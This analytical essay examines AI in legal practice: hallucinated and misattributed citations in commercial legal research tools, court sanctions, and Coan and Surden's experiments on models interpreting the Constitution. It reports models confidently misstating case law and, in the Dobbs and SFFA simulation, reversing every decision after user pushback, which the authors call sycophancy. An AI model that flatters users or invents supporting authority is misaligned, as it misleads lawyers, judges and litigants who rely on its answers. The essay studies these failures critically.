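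The definition matters because a tool can cite a real case and still mislead. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer that correctly says the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police interrogation. A lawyer can expose an invented case by searching for its name, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the claim. In the test, Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of its holding. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. The link led to a real document, so the answer could count as "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's narrow sense.

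Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI. For example, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining moral turpitude. Reasoning errors were the larger problem at Westlaw, where they contributed to 61% of hallucinated answers. Surden's explanation of RAG assumes that the right text reaches the context window and that the model reads it correctly, but either step can fail.

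The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study in 2025, but it tested products as they were in the spring of 2024. LexisNexis released a new version soon after the researchers finished testing the old one. The researchers also deliberately chose hard questions, so 17% and 33% aren't estimates of the error rate in everyday use.

A newer test does not show whether the tools have improved. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's tool for comparing state laws got 58% right and the one in Lexis+ AI got 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. These were different features from the ones Magesh and colleagues tested, and the questions measured accuracy rather than invented citations. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers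 had to cut the background they gave it.

The same study shows how much retrieval depends on design. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped develop, scored 83%. It keeps the structure of a statute intact and adds the relevant definitions and cross-references before the model reads a provision. Its score rose to 92% when the researchers corrected omissions in the government survey that served as the answer key. They made those corrections by reviewing STARA's apparent errors and did not do the same for the commercial tools, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with the commercial tools' scores.

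### Checking every output

Surden's remaining remedy is for the lawyer to check everything. This works even when the model fails, but Magesh and colleagues point out that it can use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

Software can do part of the work. Demir also tested "decision models", which assign a probability to each option instead of writing text. When Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if a decision model agreed, the number of wrong citations fell by half. But the most cautious decision model chose "none of these" for 26% of the items that did have a correct holding. A second model can therefore show a lawyer which citations to read first, but the lawyer still has to do the reading.

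### Why the court cases keep coming

The best-known failure to check is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by the citations after the other side could not find the cases. A federal judge in New York fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The programmer Willison (2025) recalls hoping at the time that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake.

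Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court documents. It held 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 712 that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). When Demir consulted it on 19 October 2026, it listed 2,203, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 cases (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support.

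Courts have responded with heavier penalties. Demir lists the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court's March 2026 decision in *Whiting v. City of Athens* among appellate decisions that punish unverified citations with fees, fines and referrals to the bar. In June, the Texas Supreme Court proposed that signing a filing should count as vouching that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Demir also cites an October 2026 federal case in New York involving a specialised tool, in which the person behind several filings admitted relying on one of Westlaw's AI tools for legal propositions without checking them.

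Rising numbers do not show that models are getting worse, because the database does not record how many filings used AI without trouble. Suppose people prepare 100,000 filings with AI and 2% of them, or 2,000, contain an invented case. If use grows fivefold while the error rate halves, there will be 5,000 such filings. People may also check less as models improve, and judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. Some of the growth comes from late discovery. The October 2026 total included 939 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held at the end of December 2025.

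Whether newer models invent fewer citations is also less clear than Surden suggests. He says in the keynote that GPT-4 hallucinated less than GPT-3.5. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) compared eight generations of ChatGPT models and, as Demir reports, found no consistent decline in invented citations. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. OpenAI has released several models since, so the results are weak evidence about the latest ones, but they show that a more capable model does not necessarily provide more reliable citations.

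### Will the problem go away?

Surden clearly expects short context windows and the need for elaborate prompts to be temporary, though he never neatly lists which limits will pass and which will last. He expects reliability problems to be "reduced, if not completely eliminated" as software takes over retrieval and prompting. In the keynote, he says that many limits will persist into the near future.

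Eliza Mik, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, is much less hopeful. In "Caveat Lector", a 2024 paper summarised in Law360's *Lawyers Need To Better Understand Perils Of AI, Paper Argues*, she argues that language models understand neither what they read nor what they write. She thinks more training data won't fix this, because a model cannot tell a learned treatise from an angry Reddit post. She doesn't think human feedback will fix it either, because it teaches a model what people prefer rather than what is true. She adds that chatbots tend to make up an argument rather than offer none, as when one was asked to argue that a subatomic particle could be president and confidently did so.

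Like Surden, Mik wants models connected to reliable sources and a person to review every output, and she sees a use for models in basic research. But they disagree about whether the errors come from something engineers can change.

Some of the evidence favours Mik. The tools that Magesh and colleagues tested stated the opposite of what cases held, even with access to legal databases, and Charlotin's database includes hundreds of cases in which a real authority did not support the claim. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise argues that some hallucination is unavoidable. It also supports her point about feedback, because human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

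However, a general lack of understanding cannot explain why error rates differ so much between systems of the same basic kind. In Demir's test, one language model wrongly picked a holding 38% of the time and another 86%. STARA beat the commercial tools by about 20 points. The tools in Magesh and colleagues' study did best on questions with a false premise, often correcting the mistake. Mik's particle example would lead us to expect the worst results on those questions.

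Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining and no further training. A system that answered from a fixed list of verified facts and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would leave too many questions unanswered to be useful to a lawyer. In practice, developers can improve the trade-off between errors and unanswered questions, but they can't remove it.

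That supports Surden on the direction of change. His hope of near-elimination is most plausible for invented cases, since software can check whether a case exists. It is much less plausible for real cases cited for claims they do not support. Whether a decision supports a claim can depend on the court, the date and the facts, and lawyers often disagree about it.

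## Should judges ask a chatbot what the law means?

The Third Amendment says that in peacetime no soldier shall "be quartered in any house" without the owner's consent. For *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden asked two models whether the Amendment bars the governor of Colorado from moving into a private home without permission. GPT-4o, which they elsewhere call GPT-4, answered that it does not, because a governor is not a soldier, but added that other laws would probably keep the governor out. Claude 3 Opus answered that it does, because the Amendment covers any government official. Both answers were confident and well written, so a judge who asked only one model would have had no sign that the other disagreed.

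Coan and Surden think the models made different choices about how to read the text. GPT-4o's answer relied on the literal meaning of "soldier", while Claude's relied on the Amendment's purpose of keeping the government out of people's homes. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), a short version of the article for Lawfare, they write that neither answer was "wrong" in any straightforward sense.

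But Claude also supported its reading by saying that the Amendment "has been interpreted to apply to any agent of the government". Courts have rarely interpreted the Amendment, and in *Mitchell v. City of Henderson* (2015) a federal judge in Nevada held that police officers accused of occupying a house were not soldiers. Claude's reading may be defensible, but its account of the case law was wrong, and Coan and Surden don't mention this. Their example therefore mixes a choice about values with a mistake that a judge could have caught by looking up the cases.

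### Why the answers vary

Coan and Surden give three technical reasons why judges may get different answers to the same question. One is that companies train their models on different text, tune them with different sample answers and add different hidden instructions to each user's prompt. Some models also store facts about the user. A judge who has often asked for a particular style of analysis might later get it without asking, and might not notice.

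Another reason is prompt sensitivity, which means that a model's answer can change with the wording or framing of the question. This is a side effect of self-attention, which lets every word in the prompt influence the answer. Coan and Surden suggest that adding "government official" to the question about the governor might change the answer, although they don't report trying it. The last reason is randomness. The software chooses each word partly by chance, so the same model can occasionally reach different conclusions from identical prompts.

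Coan and Surden report only one answer from each model in the governor example, so the example can't separate these causes. Even two identical models would give different answers in half of such comparisons if each produced "yes" half the time.

Larger experiments give better evidence of prompt sensitivity. Jonathan Choi, who also worked on the early trials with law students, tested models on 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found them unreliable, according to *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama and colleagues, 2025). That paper's own tests found that models' legal interpretations were unstable and differed from people's. A paraphrase should keep a question's meaning, so a model that changes its answer is reacting to wording that shouldn't matter.

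### Questions without a single answer

Coan and Surden's main objection would apply even to a model that always gave the same answer. They argue that many legal questions have no single correct answer, so whoever answers them has to choose among competing values. To rule on the governor, a judge must decide whether the Amendment's words or its purpose should control, whether to follow its original or its current meaning, and how much the practical effects matter. A model's answer includes a choice on each of these questions without showing the judge that there were choices to make.

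Lawyers have argued about such choices for more than a century. Formalists think the law determines the result in most cases, or at least that judges should decide as if it did, without drawing on their own moral and political views. Realists think the law often leaves several results open and that judges' values inevitably help decide between them. Many also think this is good.

Originalism is the best-known formalist approach to the Constitution. Under its most common form today, judges should follow the meaning the text had for the public when it was adopted. Many originalists defend it as a way to restrain judges, and Coan and Surden expect those originalists to find an "interpretation machine" attractive. Living constitutionalists, who let the Constitution's meaning develop over time, are closer to the realists.

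Surden took a position between the two camps in a 2011 article, *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*. He argued that law is fairly determinate in some areas and open in others, and that scholars had neglected the determinate areas, which suit computers better. For example, a question about a filing deadline usually has one right answer, while judges have disagreed for decades about whether the Constitution protects abortion. It therefore makes sense for judges to ask which kind of question they have before they consult a model, although it is often hard to tell.

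Models' differences over values are clearer in contract law than in the governor example. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, John Rizner describes an experiment in which he and Matthew Krzus asked five AI systems whether a party should break a contract after receiving a better offer if it could fully compensate the other side. They collected 158,388 answers. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. Bad arithmetic cannot explain the gap, because all the models correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract would be profitable, about $2,001.

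When told to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 percentage points more often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it 21 points less often. Rizner works for Filevine, a legal software company that issued the study as a working paper. Even so, a gap of 96 points over so many answers is not due to chance, and it is much better evidence for Coan and Surden's view than their own example.

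### The abortion and affirmative action test

Coan and Surden also asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide two Supreme Court cases. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), or SFFA, it ruled against the use of race in university admissions. Coan and Surden told each model to act as a Supreme Court justice and write a three-page opinion based on the law as of 1 June 2022, before either decision. The opinion had to begin with a clear yes or no.

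They wrote four versions of the prompt. One specified no method, and another asked for a liberal, living-constitutionalist approach like that of Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. The other two asked for originalism, which the short version only named. In the long version, they warned that the original meaning is often unclear and told the model to treat it as settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognised it. Otherwise, the model could consider precedent, moral reasoning and other factors.

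| Method in the prompt | May states ban abortion before viability? | May universities consider race? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes |
| Living constitutionalism | No | Yes |
| Originalism, short version | Yes | No |
| Originalism, long version | No | Article inconsistent |

The two models agreed on every prompt. When no method was specified, they followed the precedents of the time, and when told to be originalists, they voted to overrule those precedents. The article is inconsistent about the long originalist prompt in the affirmative action case. The table of results shows both models voting against affirmative action, but the discussion describes them as following precedent. So the longer prompt clearly changed the result only in the abortion case.

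Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments. When ChatGPT had voted for abortion rights, for example, they pointed out that the Constitution never mentions abortion and that judges have less democratic legitimacy than state legislatures, and told it to consider these points and "rewrite your decision". Both models reversed their decisions in all eight cases. Coan and Surden attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and ask which answer a judge should treat as the model's real conclusion.

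They call the exercise a simple simulation and warn against generalising from it. They don't say how many times they ran each prompt, and the tables give only one answer for each combination. They note that a stronger test would have included the parties' briefs and hundreds or thousands of queries.

The wording of the follow-up is also a problem. "Rewrite your decision" can sound like an instruction to change it, and people also change their minds when they hear a good argument. Coan and Surden could have tested whether the quality of the arguments mattered by giving the models some bad ones too. But the models had started on both sides of both questions and moved to the other side each time, so the strength of one side's arguments can't explain the changes. The models sided with whichever argument came last, which is a poor way to decide a case whether or not "sycophancy" is the right word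 for it.

The switch to originalism is less worrying, because a model told to apply originalism should do so. The models may also have been repeating what they had read. Claude 3 Opus's training data ran to August 2023, after both decisions, and telling it to apply the law of June 2022 didn't erase what it had learned from that data.

This may also explain a result that puzzled Coan and Surden. Many scholars think the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment allows affirmative action, yet both models, told only to be originalists, voted against it. Coan and Surden suggest that the models associated originalism with conservative politics. But Justice Clarence Thomas had published an originalist argument against affirmative action in SFFA, so Claude, at least, may have drawn on that argument directly.

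### Does judgment only change places?

Coan and Surden sum up their argument as the "law of conservation of judgment". By judgment they mean moral and political choices, which they think can move from one person or stage of a decision to another. When someone removes judgment from one stage, they write, "it inevitably pops up somewhere else".

They argue that a hard constitutional case requires a choice among values. A judge who tells the model which method to use has already made much of that choice. Otherwise, the choice depends on the model's training, its hidden instructions and chance. The judge also has to justify using a model at all. So the judge can't avoid judgment by using a model, however good the model becomes.

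This is a good argument against expecting a model to be neutral. It doesn't show that the amount of judgment stays the same, which is what "conservation" would mean in physics. Coan and Surden concede that the analogy is rough and that nobody can readily measure judgment, but some comparisons are possible without measuring it.

If judges choose a method in each of 1,000 similar cases, they have 1,000 chances to favour a party they like. If their court instead publishes one model and one prompt in advance, it chooses once, before it knows who will benefit. The court still has to defend that choice, but its judges have far less room for favouritism. Legislatures do something similar when they replace "drive at a reasonable speed" with a limit of 60 miles an hour. Surden's 2011 thesis also implies that some laws require less judgment than others, as a deadline does compared with a right to "due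 process".

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Jack Kieffaber (2026) makes the opposite case, arguing that textualists, who want judges to follow the words of a law, should welcome machine judges. He imagines a new country in which elected legislators write the laws and a single state-run model applies them. The model could also give advisory opinions before people act. Only the legislators would choose among values. Prompt sensitivity is a serious problem for this plan, because two people could describe the same conduct in different words and get different advice.

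Who exercises judgment may matter more than how much judgment there is. Judges give reasons in public and higher courts can reverse them, whereas a company that trains a model answers to its owners. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue that private interests inherently shape language models, which makes them unreliable arbiters of what words mean. This is a better reason to worry about delegating interpretation to a model than the idea that judgment is conserved, because it holds even if the model reduces the total amount of judgment.

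An experiment on GPT-4o also counts against a strict conservation law. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated a study in which 31 federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The study varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. Using the model therefore removed sympathy's influence on the decision, and Posner and Saran could not restore it by prompting the model to act more like the judges.

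The 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, so only about eight saw each one, and the comparison provides better evidence about GPT-4o than about judges. It also doesn't contradict Coan and Surden's finding on sycophancy, because a model's answer can be unaffected by a defendant's sad story and still change when a user argues with it.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner reported another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, while the human judges disagreed and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Posner was not sure that this made the models better judges. He said that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them on the bench. He said he would rather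 have a human flip the coin in close cases.

### Newsom's dictionary and Unikowsky's judge

Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in Atlanta, has asked language models what words ordinarily mean, a much narrower use than deciding a case. One question in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024) was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In a separate opinion, Newsom reported asking models for the word's ordinary meaning, though the answer did not affect the outcome. He tentatively suggested that judges might use models as one tool among many. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked them about the phrase "physically restrained".

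Coan and Surden are fairly comfortable with this use. They think a model can help with ordinary meaning if the judge supplies relevant context, tries several versions of the question and treats the answers only as information. Later experiments suggest that judges need more caution even with these precautions, because Choi and Purushothama's team tested models as interpreters of legal language and found them unstable.

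Parker Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, thinks practical problems make widespread use of chatbots to interpret the law undesirable for now, but proposes a way to improve the method. A judge would generate many answers and sort them into categories to find what they have in common. This reduces the effect of randomness but not the effect of the question's wording, since the answers still show only how one model responds to one prompt.

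Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer and former Supreme Court clerk, goes much further, arguing that models can already decide cases and should do so. In 2024 he had Claude 3 Opus decide Supreme Court cases, and it often reached the same result as the Court. It also proposed new legal standards and spotted methodological errors in expert testimony, according to Best of AI's summary of his post, *In AI We Trust Part II*. He concluded that Claude was at least 5,000 times faster than people and produced work of similar or better quality.

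Agreement with the Court is a weak test of quality. The justices reverse the lower court in about two-thirds of the cases they hear, so a program that always voted to reverse would also agree with them often. Expert opinion is better evidence. After Unikowsky tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a dispute about a defendant's right to confront witnesses, Justice Elena Kagan said it had done "an exceptional job" with an extremely difficult question, Above the Law reports. By March 2026 the idea was familiar enough that Justice Samuel Alito asked Unikowsky during a Supreme Court argument whether the Court should ask Claude to decide the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

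Coan and Surden praise Unikowsky's understanding of the models but think he is too enthusiastic about them. They accept that a model can analyse a case well, but argue that good analysis doesn't settle which values a court should prefer, and that someone still has to frame the question. This is a strong argument against letting Claude decide a case like *Dobbs*. It is much weaker where the law is clear, and there they partly agree with him.

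They also set aside the question of whether human decisions are morally special. Joseph Avery (2026) takes it up in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asking whether law made by machines could have the same authority as law made by people, even if the reasoning were identical. If law's authority depends on people deliberating about it, Unikowsky's evidence of speed and quality cannot show that Claude should be a judge.

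### What judges should do, and what courts allow

Coan and Surden recommend that judges start with modest uses, such as research, editing, summaries and looking for weaknesses in a draft opinion. They want judges to gain AI literacy first, meaning they know enough about how models work, and where they fail, to use them responsibly. A judge should know which model is answering, give it the relevant legal text and check what it produces.

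On contested questions, they advise asking for several competing perspectives instead of a verdict. When they did this for the question about the governor, ChatGPT gave arguments from the text, original meaning, constitutional structure, privacy and federalism. They also suggest asking the model to list its assumptions. They concede that the list may not describe how the model reached its answer, but a judge can still use it to see what needs deciding.

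Their most useful advice is to ask the same question in several ways. If the answers conflict, the judge learns not to rely on any of them, but agreement is less informative. In the simulation, two models from different companies gave the same answer to every prompt and then abandoned all of those answers.

They expect busy lower courts to go beyond these uses and let models decide routine cases. Those courts have heavy caseloads and few staff, and Supreme Court precedent usually leaves them little room to disagree. Coan and Surden think the temptation will become "irresistible", and that judges will at first hide the practice behind a "fig leaf of independent human judgment". The prediction is plausible, but someone has to decide which cases are routine, and a case can look easy because a litigant without a lawyer missed the best argument. Coan and Surden call for "robust frameworks" to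 sort the cases but do not propose any.

The federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 allows judges and their staff to use AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases. It also tells them to check the output and take particular care with novel legal questions. Most of what Coan and Surden recommend is consistent with the guidance, but the delegation they expect would go against it. The guidance leaves individual courts to set their own rules.

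Those rules vary widely. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 responses. About a third of respondents permitted or encouraged AI use in their chambers, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. More than 60% had used AI in their own judicial work, but only 22.4% did so at least weekly. Legal research was the most common use, and judges preferred specialised legal tools to general chatbots.

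With so few responses, sampling error alone is about nine percentage points either way, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Judges' main uses of AI are still the modest ones that Coan and Surden favour. AI literacy is further from being achieved, since 45.5% of judges said that court administrators had not offered them AI training. Three-quarters of those offered training attended.

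A survey is unlikely to find the hidden delegation that Coan and Surden predict, because a judge who lets a model decide cases has good reason not to say so. Some unreviewed AI work has already become public. In October 2025, two federal trial judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained serious errors and were issued before the usual review. Both judges had withdrawn the orders after lawyers pointed out the mistakes.
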